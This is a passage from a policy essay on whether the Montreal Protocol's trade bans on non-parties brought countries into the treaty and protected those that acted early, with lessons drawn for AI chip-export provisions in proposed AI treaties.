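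Barrett thinks this is the main reason the ozone treaty's threat was credible. He notes that leakage, ironically, makes it harder for one country to act alone but helps a group deter free riders. *Trade sanctions and green trade liberalization* (Naghavi, 2010) reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which a punitive tariff keeps polluting industry from relocating completely. If the required standards are not too strict for the damage at stake, the model's only stable outcome is that countries comply and trade freely.

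In his 2008 article, Barrett also writes that the ozone restrictions never had to be imposed. This slightly overstates the case, since the import ban applied from 1990, when some countries had not yet joined. But the logic carries over to other treaties. A government that limited AI training at home while selling chips to a holdout might see its developers move there to use them, and would then have its own reason to stop the sales.

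### Stopping leakage and punishing free riders

A measure can stop leakage without making any country join. Barrett illustrates this with border taxes on carbon. A country that makes its own firms pay for their emissions could charge importers the same price for the emissions released in making their goods, and give its exporters a rebate. Foreign firms would then gain no advantage from their governments' inaction, and firms would have no reason to move production abroad. But the foreign countries would still benefit from others' cuts without making any themselves. In the ten-country example, such a measure takes away any extra business the outsider won through leakage, but the outsider still saves 4 by not joining.

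A trade ban deters free riding only if a country loses more from the ban than it saves by staying out of the agreement. Because the ban is meant to coerce, it can be crude and needs no estimate of the emissions behind each product. A border tax does need that estimate, and emissions may differ greatly even between identical products from the same country if their makers used different sources of electricity.

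It is harder to defend for the same reason. Barrett asks who should decide what a particular country ought to do, and how severe the penalty should be if it refuses. Countries that consider the treaty unfair may retaliate, which could start a trade war. Some countries may damage the environment but have little interest in preventing the damage, and Barrett thinks it is wrong to treat them as free riders. He thinks the ozone treaty's threat was fair partly because payments covered developing countries' costs.

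Article 4's import bans mainly limited leakage. Its export ban mostly punished non-parties, though it also stopped a refrigerator maker from moving to a non-party and importing CFCs from its home country.

If the penalty applied only to outsiders, a country could join and then ignore the rules. Barrett argues that a threat strong enough to make countries join will also make them comply, because a country usually gains less by breaking the rules than by staying out. When Russia looked likely to miss its obligations under the ozone treaty, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, which he reports worked.

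Linking trade to another issue also puts trade at risk. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, shows that if a government's trade and environmental goals are independent, linking them strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* describes a similar trade-off, in which linkage may lead more countries to cooperate on the public good but fewer to cooperate on the issue tied to it.

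### When countries differ

The ten countries so far have been identical, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. In *Forging a global environmental agreement through trade sanctions on free riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2014) studied a climate treaty among two groups of five countries that trade fuel and consumer goods. The groups could differ in how much climate change harms them or in how much fuel they want. In their scenario, nine countries have signed, and the tenth must choose between joining and facing a complete trade embargo.

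They compared what the tenth country would do with and without the embargo. Sometimes the embargo was unnecessary, because the country would have joined anyway. Sometimes it was ineffective, because the country preferred to stay out and lose its trade. It could also break up a treaty that would have held under free trade.

If all ten countries are alike, members have nothing to gain from trading with one another, and the only trade is between them and the outsider. An embargo therefore leaves every country self-sufficient, and a self-sufficient outsider does better by free riding. But if members want very different amounts of fuel, they keep trading among themselves during the embargo, and the outsider misses out on the gains from that trade.

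When demand for fuel differed widely between countries, the embargo kept all ten countries in the agreement in some cases. But in each of these cases, one group of members would have been worse off enforcing the embargo than ignoring the free rider, so the threat was not credible. Payments between members solved this problem in a small share of these cases, when extraction costs were neither very low nor very high.

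These results come from simulations with particular numbers, and Eichner and Pethig do not present them as general laws. The simulated embargo also covers all trade, whereas the ozone treaty cut off a short list of goods. A narrower ban is more credible because it hurts its members less, but it also hurts a holdout less. Earlier models gave mixed results too. As Eichner and Pethig recount, Barrett found in a 1997 model that the threat of sanctions could support full participation, while in a 1999 model he found a trade ban that was effective but not credible. When the 1997 model was later extended to unequal countries, sanctions could be credible but could not achieve full participation.

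None of this accounts for divisions within countries. Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told Inside Climate News that the main obstacle to climate action is the political power of fossil fuel companies, rather than free riding between states. If Green is right, a government may stay out of a treaty that would benefit the country as a whole because the firms that would lose from it are better organised than everyone else. A trade ban might still help, since it gives exporters in that country a reason to lobby for joining.

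## Did the bans bring the holdouts in?

In theory, a trade ban brings a country into a treaty if the country would lose more in trade by staying out than it would save. South Korea fits this description best, and the OECD calls it perhaps the most important example of the bans' influence. China and India fit it less well, because both refused to join until richer countries agreed to pay.

### South Korea

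South Korea could probably have managed without buying CFCs from members. Its factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could have gone on to supply all its own needs. Joining also looked expensive, because early estimates put the cost of adapting Korean industry far above what the country could expect from the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay developing countries' extra costs of complying.

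Customers were harder to replace than suppliers. Korean firms exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. The United States and all twelve members of the European Community had ratified the Protocol by the end of 1988, so Korea risked losing its best markets by staying out.

Korea joined the Protocol on 27 February 1992, exactly three months after the UN circulated the list of products that members would stop importing from non-parties. Its later ratifications also fell close to trade deadlines. UNEP records that Korea joined the London Amendment in December 1992, eight months before members had to stop trading methyl chloroform, a solvent used in electronics, with countries outside that amendment. It accepted the Beijing Amendment on 9 January 2004, eight days after the ban on trading HCFCs with outsiders began. Korean officials seem to have been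 paying attention to the deadlines, though the timing doesn't prove that the bans drove their decisions.

The threat to electronics was weaker than the $13.5 billion figure suggests. Electronics firms used CFC-113 and methyl chloroform to clean parts during manufacture, and O'Connor's *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) describes how firms in Korea and five other Asian economies tried to replace them. The finished goods were not on the list of banned products because they did not contain the solvents. When Korea joined, the parties had not yet ruled out restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them. They dropped the idea in 1993, after their technical panel reported that solvents used in making electronics would be undetectable in the finished product.

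If Korea joined to protect its electronics exports, it was responding to a ban that members never adopted and could hardly have enforced. Korean refrigerators and car air conditioners faced a real ban, but the OECD gives no figure for those exports. The case is good evidence that fear of losing a market can influence a government, but weaker evidence that the rules the treaty applied had that effect.

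Korea may have had other motives for joining. Lee and Whang (2004), in *Identifying Complementary Measures to Ensure the Maximum Realisation of Benefits*, a case study for the OECD, write that Korea had already chosen to take an active part in protecting the ozone layer before it joined. By the following May it had banned imports of the most damaging chemicals, and by the end of 2001 it had cut the original CFCs and halons by 69 per cent from their 1992 level. These cuts show that Korea took its obligations seriously, but a government that joined under pressure might also have made them.

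Aid is a less likely explanation for Korea's decision to join, because the expected costs far exceeded it. Korea later lost its developing-country status because it used more than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. When it regained the status in 1994, it agreed to the parties' request that countries in its position not draw on the Fund. But Korea could not have foreseen all of this when it joined in February 1992.

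Other Asian exporters joined before Korea. Singapore ratified in January 1989, Thailand in July and Malaysia in August, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, an entry in a treaty database. Electronics firms in all three countries used the same solvents as Korea's. All three joined before richer members had agreed to any fund, and before the first import ban took effect in January 1990. They get less attention than Korea but are arguably better evidence that the bans brought countries in, because money can't explain their timing.

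### China and India

China and India together had more than a third of the world's people and used little of the chemicals per person. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, counts twelve CFC factories in China and four in India by 1989. Projections at the time suggested that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the world's 1986 CFC production even if all four followed the original treaty, which gave developing countries a ten-year delay. The other parties therefore badly needed China and India to join, and both governments knew it.

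The two governments also had a strong case that the Protocol was unfair. In 1987 developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88 per cent of its CFCs. The original Protocol offered developing countries extra time to comply and a general promise of help, which many of them considered worth very little. In 1989 China proposed a fund, paid for entirely by industrialised countries, that would supply the developing world with substitutes "free of charge".

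The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund at their London meeting in June 1990. It would pay the "agreed incremental costs" of following the treaty, meaning costs a developing country would not otherwise have had. The initial budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover the accession of China and India. The parties later agreed on $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999, according to the OECD.

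Developing countries also got a say in how the Fund spent this money. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and a contested decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so neither group can outvote the other. The Fund paid out slowly in its first years, and it gave some countries a reason to build new CFC capacity quickly, because they could then claim more compensation.

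China ratified the Protocol on 14 June 1991, about a year after the London meeting. Pfluger attributes the decision mainly to economic growth. Chinese refrigerator makers, who exported a good deal, wanted the new technology and continued access to members' markets. Industries that sold mostly at home, such as foam makers, had no foreign customers pressing them to change, and the Fund's payments mattered most to them. China's environmental agency stood to gain staff, training and influence from running the projects. Its scientists had been urging action, and the government hoped for prestige.

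Trade probably mattered more to China than this emphasis on money suggests. In 1991 China imported about 40 per cent of the CFCs it used, and parties to the Protocol were due to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while the Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. The ban on refrigerators from non-parties was not due until May 1993, so it can't have caused that fall directly. Foreign buyers may have been turning away from CFCs on their own, or importers may have been preparing for the ban.

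India was more reluctant than China. Its environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, whereas China's agency had seen an opportunity. About two-thirds of India's users were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and the government did not know how to find them all. Officials also feared that India would come to depend on foreign firms for chemicals it could not make, and critics accused rich countries of "green imperialism", or forcing their environmental views on others for economic or political gain.

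India ratified on 19 June 1992, two years after the London meeting and six months before the export ban. The two-year wait may mean that India wanted more than money, although slow domestic procedures or doubts about the Fund could also explain it. Pfluger considers payments the dominant factor for both countries but still concludes that India joined partly to avoid trade sanctions.

China and India could keep increasing their CFC use after joining, because the treaty did not require developing countries to freeze consumption until 1999. Between 1986 and 1994, China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled. The payments and the bans got these governments to accept future limits, but for most of the 1990s the cuts came from richer countries.

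### When everyone else joined

The dates in LegaCarta don't quite support the view that the Fund brought developing countries into the Protocol. The OECD's account would suggest that it did, since it says that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting and that participation rose rapidly afterwards.

| Year | Ratifications | What changed for countries outside |
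|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29 | Protocol about to take effect |
| 1989 | 22 | Protocol in force from January |
| 1990 | 12 | Members stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties (January); parties agree to create the Fund (June) |
| 1991 | 11 | Fund's first budget begins; UN circulates the product list (November) |
| 1992 | 22 | London Amendment takes effect (August); parties formally establish the Fund (December) |
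| 1993 | 33 | Members stop exporting CFCs and halons to non-parties (January); product ban due (May) |
| 1994 | 16 | |

The promise of money at the London meeting did not produce an immediate rush to ratify. 27 states ratified in the eighteen months before the meeting, and no more than 18 in the eighteen months after. About 25 developing countries had already ratified before it, including Kenya, Nigeria, Venezuela and Brazil.

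The rush came about two years later, when 33 states ratified between October 1992 and May 1993, more than in 1990 and 1991 combined. The export ban began in the middle of those eight months, and the product ban was due at the end. Five countries, among them Peru and Lebanon, ratified on 31 March 1993, the last day for non-parties to claim a temporary exemption from the export ban. Many of the new members were small economies, such as Kiribati, Grenada and the Seychelles, that were unlikely to make their own CFCs and stood to lose their suppliers.

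The bans may not explain all of this rush to join. The parties formally established the Fund in December 1992, in the middle of the rush, and a developing country had to join to benefit from it. Some of the new members were also new states, including the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which formed in January 1993. Still, the bans explain the timing at least as well as the Fund does.

By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside the Protocol, with a combined population of about 120 million. None was a significant producer or consumer of the controlled chemicals, and most were newly formed or at war. Afghanistan joined in 2004 and Iraq in 2008. These governments probably had more urgent concerns than ozone or the trade in CFCs, and a stronger penalty might not have brought them in sooner.

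### What the statistical studies found

Almost every country eventually joined the Protocol, so economists looking for patterns across countries most often study how long each one took to join. A typical study estimates the chance that a country still outside a treaty will ratify it in a given year, depending on its income, politics and trade and on what other countries have done. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveys this research. These studies can show what made countries join sooner, but they are poor evidence about whether any of them would have stayed out for good.

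According to Bellelli and colleagues, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) found that countries had only a weak incentive to free ride by not ratifying the Protocol. We would expect this result if the bans had removed the advantage of staying out. We would also expect it if countries had never had much to gain by free riding, perhaps because substitutes turned out to be cheap or because they wanted to protect the ozone layer anyway.

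Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the Protocol's ratification dates to estimate whether, on balance, each country's ratification sped up or delayed the others', and by how much. In Wagner's model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. A ratification speeds up the others if it makes joining more attractive and delays them if it makes staying out more attractive.

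Countries that ratified the Montreal Protocol encouraged others to do the same. According to Bellelli and colleagues, this shortened the time to ratification by 12 per cent on average, or 208 days. Concern for reputation and fairness played a part, but economic ties seem to have mattered most, with trade relationships accounting for an 11 per cent reduction. This is consistent with the tipping-point model, but the effect is modest compared with the nearly four years China took to ratify.

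Some of the trade effect that Wagner found may also reflect ordinary influence rather than the trade bans. A country that depends heavily on the American market may follow Washington's lead on a treaty for reasons other than a ban. Schneider and Urpelainen (2013), whose work Bellelli and colleagues describe, studied the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms that the European Union promoted and the United States opposed. They found that the more a country depended on one of the two powers, economically or diplomatically, the more closely it followed that power's position.

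The most useful comparison for judging the bans is *Does trade openness promote multilateral environmental cooperation?* (Neumayer 2002), which covers six treaties and 175 countries. Three of the treaties restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals and CITES, which covers endangered species. The other three are the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety and the Convention on Biological Diversity. A country's levels of imports and exports helped to explain its participation in the treaties that restrict trade, but had no statistically significant effect on its participation in the other three.

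The result suggests that trade restrictions themselves mattered, because if trading countries simply liked environmental treaties more, they should have been keener on all six. But six treaties is a small sample, and the three that restrict trade also differ from the rest in dealing with things that companies ship across borders. Exporters might have wanted common rules for these even without a penalty for outsiders.

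Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, studied a different link between ozone and trade. Since 1994, some regional trade agreements have required their members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol. The researchers found 44 agreements with such a clause, 25 of which included the United States, the European Union or Canada. They tested whether countries with more trade agreements, and more of these clauses, ratified the Protocol's amendments sooner.

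The table gives ranges because the estimates come from two statistical models. The first compares countries' chances of ratifying after allowing for income, region and developing-country status. The second, the paper's preferred model, also allows for any lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

| Amendment | Increase in yearly chance of ratifying, per trade agreement | Further increase, per ozone clause |
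|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

The ranges are wide, but all the figures are positive, and the effect of the ozone clauses is statistically significant in the preferred model. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that countries hurried to ratify so that the Protocol's ban would not undercut their new trade deals. That is plausible, but a government opening up to the world might sign trade agreements and environmental treaties at about the same time anyway, and the preferred model does not account for such changes within a country. The trade partners may also have asked for ratification directly.

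The study could not test the original Protocol, because most countries had joined before any trade agreement with an ozone clause took effect. It also could not compare countries that faced a trade ban with countries that did not, since Article 4 applied to all of them. So although the study is good evidence that adding ozone commitments to trade deals speeds up ratification, it is only indirect evidence that the 1987 bans worked.

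The average ratification times give less support to the idea that the bans brought countries in. Developing countries took an average of 7.8 years to ratify the London Amendment, which puts the average ratification in about 1998. The amendment's trade ban began in August 1993, so the typical developing country was subject to it, at least on paper, for about five years before ratifying.

The Copenhagen Amendment's own trade ban covered only HBFCs, a group of chemicals for which the parties had identified no uses, so the ban gave countries almost no reason to ratify. If trade bans drove ratification, countries should have taken much longer to ratify Copenhagen than London. Developing countries took 7.9 years, almost the same as for London, while developed countries took 5.4 years, compared with 4.4 for London. The comparison is rough because later amendments banned trade in more important chemicals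 with countries outside Copenhagen, which may have hurried the slowest ones. Even so, it suggests that the trade at stake had little effect on when many governments ratified amendments.

Enforcement may have been too mild to change this. Korea exported 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18 tonnes in 2009 to a country that had not joined the Copenhagen Amendment. These exports broke the rules on trade with non-parties. UNEP records that the parties noted the breach, accepted Korea's promise to authorise no more such exports and took no further action.

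### Bans or money?

The OECD lists six reasons besides export restrictions why Korea and other countries joined:

- a shared interest in protecting the ozone layer, and rising public concern about it
- the prospect of financial help
- technical cooperation on substitutes
- the ten-year delay for developing countries
- the accounting rule of 1993, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join
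- clear signals from multinational companies that they would abandon the chemicals

It could not separate their contributions, partly because the factors depend on one another. The accounting rule is itself a penalty on trade with non-parties. The bans also helped convince companies that no large market for CFCs would remain, which gave them more reason to develop substitutes.

Many commentators nonetheless credit the bans with bringing several countries into the treaty. The OECD refers readers to Duncan Brack's book *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) for examples, and takes much of its account of Korea from the book. Some of the treaty's negotiators later said that the main aim of the bans had been to get as many countries as possible to join. Others saw wider membership as a side effect of rules meant to keep the industry from moving abroad.

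Pfluger argues instead that payments did more than the threat of sanctions to bring countries in. On this account, the Protocol is a poor template for other treaties, because few environmental problems can be solved with such clearly defined and affordable payments. But the argument is based on China and India, which had the most bargaining power and the largest domestic markets, so payments would naturally matter more to them than to Korea, let alone Kiribati.

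Research on other treaties also suggests that financial help encourages countries to join. Bellelli and colleagues cite a study by Spilker and Koubi of 220 environmental treaties and 162 countries, which found that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that offered developing countries financial or technical help. Another study found that countries were more likely to ratify treaties with a fund. But penalties don't seem to deter countries from joining. Across 200 treaties, Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi found that tighter obligations reduced participation, while stricter monitoring and enforcement did not.

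Payments and bans may work better together than either alone. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the Protocol, finds conditions under which payments and sanctions together can keep cooperation stable. It also argues that developing countries could have demanded more money than they did, and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable.

The OECD thinks the Fund brought in China and India first, and that their joining gave the treaty enough members for the bans to make membership worthwhile for practically everyone else. This is broadly convincing, but it doesn't fit countries that depended on exports to rich markets. More than 60 states had ratified before China did, including the United States, Japan and the whole European Community. Korea's electronics firms would have worried about losing those markets whatever China and India decided.

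The claim that the bans brought holdouts in fits countries that needed to import CFCs much better than countries that could make their own. But Article 4 could not stop non-parties from trading with one another. Although China was short of CFCs in 1991, it could have stayed out, built more factories and supplied every other country that parties refused to sell to. The 1993 export ban would then have had little effect on small importers. By paying China and India to join, richer parties also removed the two outsiders most able to make the ban ineffective.

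The bans probably brought some countries in and hurried others, especially small countries that relied on members for supplies and countries that exported to rich markets. The evidence is mostly dates, a few well-documented cases and Neumayer's comparison of six treaties, which is too thin to support a precise figure for the effect. The case that the bans would have brought in China and India without the Fund is much weaker. Both had large home markets and their own CFC factories, and both held out until the other parties offered to pay.

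## Were the countries that acted first protected from being undercut?

When the United States banned most CFC aerosols in March 1978, no treaty stopped producers elsewhere from continuing to make them. The European Community committed in 1980 only to cap production capacity and cut aerosol use by 30 per cent. The Protocol's first trade ban took effect in January 1990, so American firms had no protection of this kind for nearly twelve years.

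### Why American producers wanted common limits

The 1978 ban removed a large part of the home market for American CFC producers without raising their production costs, while most foreign producers kept their aerosol customers. By the mid-1980s stricter domestic rules seemed inevitable to American firms, so they preferred uniform international limits. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that they did not want to bear costs that their foreign competitors escaped. Firms working on replacement chemicals, including DuPont, also stood to gain customers abroad if other countries had to give up CFCs.

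According to *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003), they changed position only about three months before the negotiations were due to start, when a coalition of about 500 American producers and users came out in favour of international regulation. European chemical companies were less keen, partly because they thought the Americans were ahead of them in developing substitutes.

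Fear of a handicap therefore led American industry to lobby for the treaty, but only because the firms believed their own government would regulate them anyway. If they had thought they could block domestic rules, opposing all regulation would have been cheaper.

### The race for a better baseline

The treaty gave no credit for early action, because it set each country's cuts as a percentage of its 1986 level. Suppose two countries each use 100 tonnes of CFCs, and one of them bans aerosols and falls to 70. If a treaty then requires both to halve their use, the country that acted first is limited to 35 tonnes and the other to 50. A country that expects such a treaty has a reason to produce more beforehand, so that its cut starts from a higher level.

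Auffhammer and colleagues tried to measure whether this happened. They lacked figures for most individual countries, so they treated the world as two players: the United States, and a group consisting mainly of European and Japanese producers. Using output of the two main CFCs from 1958 to 1987, they estimated an equation for each player. The American one was, in simplified form:

US output = *a* + *b* × (output elsewhere) + *c* × (oil price) + *d* × (US GDP)

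The oil price stands in for production costs and GDP for demand. The number *b* measures how much the United States responded to production elsewhere. A higher number means a player increased its own output more in response to its rival's. Auffhammer and colleagues let *b* change in 1975, after scientists had linked CFCs to ozone loss, and again in 1983, which they treat as the start of serious movement towards binding limits.

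| Period | Extra US output per extra tonne made elsewhere | Extra output elsewhere per extra tonne made in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–74 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–82 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–87 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

American producers became less aggressive and the others became more aggressive. On balance, these changes added about 200,000 tonnes to world production in the four years before the treaty, roughly 1 per cent of all the CFCs ever made.

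The prospect of a treaty probably did not cause all of this. The 200,000 tonnes comes from comparing 1983–87 with 1958–74, and most of the change outside the United States had already happened by 1975–82. Auffhammer and colleagues link that earlier change to the American aerosol ban, after which foreign producers moved to take over part of the market that US firms had held. The further rise from 1.69 to 1.78 is well within statistical uncertainty. With only thirty years of data and two players, the study is better evidence that the first mover lost market share than that its rivals were inflating their baselines.

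A trade ban on non-parties can't prevent either problem, because until a treaty exists there are no non-parties. Negotiators can remove the incentive to inflate baselines by choosing a base year from before the talks began. An AI treaty that capped each country's computing power at a percentage of its current level would give governments that expected it a similar incentive to build data centres quickly.

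### Moving the plant abroad

Once the treaty was in force, members faced a different threat, that companies would move production to non-parties. If an American company with a shrinking production limit had built a CFC plant in a non-party in 1990, the import ban would have stopped it from shipping the gas home. From May 1993, it could not have shipped home refrigerators containing the gas either. It could have sold only to the host country and other non-parties, a market that shrank whenever another country joined. If the host joined, the plant would have come under the treaty's limits.

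A country's consumption limit already counted imported chemicals, so foreign CFCs could not lawfully have increased the total that Americans used, even without a ban on importing them. But they could have replaced American-made CFCs within that total, because buyers would have chosen the cheapest supplier. The ban on importing the chemicals kept producers outside the treaty from taking those sales. The ban on importing products that contained CFCs mattered more for the ozone layer, because the gas inside an imported refrigerator did not count towards the importing country's limit.

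The OECD found very few documented cases of companies moving production to escape the treaty's controls. It gave no count and described no systematic search. It attributed the small number of cases to all the incentives to join the treaty, including the Multilateral Fund, and not to the trade bans alone.

The finding could mean that the bans deterred companies from moving, or that there was soon almost nowhere to move to. By 1997 most of the countries still outside the protocol were new states or at war, and few chemical companies would have built a plant there even if they had been free to export from it. The years from 1989 to mid-1991 are more informative, because China, India and South Korea were all still outside, and a company could have found both an industrial base and a large local market there. If few companies moved to these countries, the bans may well have been one reason. But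 a new plant takes years to pay for itself, and companies could already see that the market for CFCs would shrink.

Companies could also more easily produce in a developing country that had already joined. DeSombre reports that CFC producers from developed countries set up joint ventures with firms in developing member states to keep making the chemicals. The ten-year delay made this lawful, and the non-party bans did not apply. Some researchers argue that the ventures led developing countries to use more CFCs than they otherwise would have. So the shortage of documented moves to non-parties does not show that production stayed where it was.

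The bans made moving to a non-party a poor investment, but the growth in membership probably did more to prevent such moves. The bans also helped indirectly, to the extent that they led countries to join.

### Smuggling

Developed countries ended most CFC production for their own use at the end of 1995, but many of their citizens still owned equipment that needed CFCs. About 90 per cent of American cars had air conditioning, and converting an older unit to a substitute cost between $200 and $800. The United States also taxed CFCs, at a rate that rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. By the middle of the decade, many of the chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax. A garage that bought smuggled CFCs could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister.

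Smugglers had no shortage of CFCs. Developing countries could still make them, developed countries could make some for export to developing countries, and Russia had fallen behind its phase-out schedule. Recycled CFCs remained legal everywhere and were hard to tell from new ones, so some smugglers relabelled new gas as recycled. Others declared that a cargo was only passing through an American port to another country, then never sent it on. Some carried CFCs over the border from Mexico, where they were cheap to make, or Canada, where the tax was lower.

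The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes a year for this illegal trade but does not explain how it was calculated. If the figure is right, the trade was about half the size of the European Union's reported consumption of CFCs and halons in 1994. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market.

Article 4 did little to stop the smuggling, because it restricted trade with non-parties, and Russia, Mexico and Canada were all parties. The smuggling did the most harm to those who had acted early, because firms that had paid to switch to substitutes had to compete with firms using cheap illegal CFCs. In Europe, the black market may also have weakened the incentive to switch by keeping CFC prices down.

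In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, starting in 2000 at the earliest. Licences let officials compare one country's export records with another's import records and look for missing cargoes. However, an exporter did not need the importing country's consent, and the parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up licensing.

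They did adopt one trade restriction aimed at members. Under the new Article 4A, a country that is still making a chemical after its phase-out deadline may not export used or recycled supplies of it, except for destruction. This made it harder to pass off new CFCs as recycled ones and left the country's recycled stock available for its own users.

DeSombre did not expect the black market to last. Car air conditioners wear out fairly quickly, new ones did not use CFCs, and large industrial users avoided smuggled gas because it was often impure. This reasoning was sound for CFCs smuggled to service old equipment, but some manufacturers also wanted CFCs for new products.

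### New CFC-11 after the global ban

All CFC production for ordinary uses was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, would still leak from old buildings and refrigerators for decades, but the leaks should have declined steadily.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50 per cent, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia.

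Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate that yearly CFC-11 emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about 25 per cent. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to start releasing CFC-11 much faster than before. Countries reported almost no production after 2006, so the most likely explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

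In 2019 Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of it using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. According to UNEP's summary of their results, at least 40 to 60 per cent of the unexpected emissions came from eastern China. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest, though a later American study found that western and tropical Asia had probably contributed. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the measurements could not identify the industry responsible. However, investigations by journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had pointed to Chinese foam manufacturers.

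These factories had made more gas than was emitted, because most of it stays trapped in the foam for years. UNEP's *CFC-11* estimates undisclosed production of between 320,000 and 700,000 tonnes from 2007 to 2019. At the industry's peak in the late 1980s, the world made about 400,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. The likely motives included the price and availability of the alternatives and the difficulty of making foam with them.

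After the scientists published their findings, China moved fairly quickly to close illegal plants, tighten enforcement and introduce laboratory tests for CFC-11 in products. Global CFC-11 emissions fell to about 45,000 tonnes a year in 2019 and 2020, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), an essay on reforming the treaty. About 300,000 tonnes of the illegal gas may still be in foam and will leak out slowly unless someone destroys it, but UNEP expects only a small delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

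Atmospheric scientists, not the treaty's reporting system, caught the problem about eleven years after the undisclosed production is thought to have begun. The essay concludes that the treaty needs more monitoring stations, stricter reporting and independent checks on importers and exporters.

### Members that break the rules

China had been a party since 1991, so Article 4's bans on trade with non-parties did not apply to it. The article gave foam makers that paid for legal alternatives no protection from competitors that used illegal CFC-11.

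The treaty deals with members in breach through a separate procedure. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996) examines how it worked up to the end of 1995. A committee of ten countries can question a member, publicise the problem and recommend action, but the full meeting of the parties makes the decision. This worked when compliance was fairly easy. In 1993, for example, the committee summoned nine countries that had persistently failed to report basic data. Six came, and five of them supplied the data at the meeting or shortly before it. Harder cases needed a threat, as when Mauritania ignored requests for its data until it faced losing its money from the Multilateral Fund, and then responded almost at once.

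Victor also found that the trade bans may have made it harder to police members. Many developing countries had joined to avoid the bans without knowing how they would meet their obligations, so they were wary of giving the committee stronger powers. This complicates Barrett's argument that a penalty strong enough to make countries join will also make them comply. The penalty can make them comply only if other members are willing to use it against a fellow member, and governments that joined reluctantly have reason to oppose that.

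An AI treaty with a similar ban would have the same weakness. The ban would give governments a reason to sign, but a government that signed and then secretly trained a model above the agreed limit would keep its access to chips and markets until it was caught. The unilateral-handicap objection would then apply within the treaty, because a country that kept its promises could still lose the lead to another member. Such cheating would also be harder to spot than a holdout's open refusal to accept the limits.

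Members would therefore need a way to detect cheating and an advance agreement to cut off any member that cheats. They would also need to act much faster than the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. Eleven years of undetected CFC-11 production only slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but if a member secretly built an AI system that nobody could control, finding out eleven years later would be too late to help.

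## Which AI proposals would penalise countries that stay out?

Two draft treaties from 2025 would stop members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that have not joined. A 2023 plan by Trager and others would also ban some imports from non-members. Governments have not agreed to any such restrictions so far.

### Withholding chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that building artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, with present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence and any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about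 three times that many.

Only parties could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Under Article VI, a new International Superintelligence Agency would have to authorise each sale, using a different test for each kind:

- For AI chips sold to a party, the agency would start from a presumption of approval.
- For chipmaking equipment sold to a party, it would first assess the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty.
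- For either of these sold to a non-party, it would start from a presumption of denial.
- Other advanced chips could go to a non-party only with its permission.

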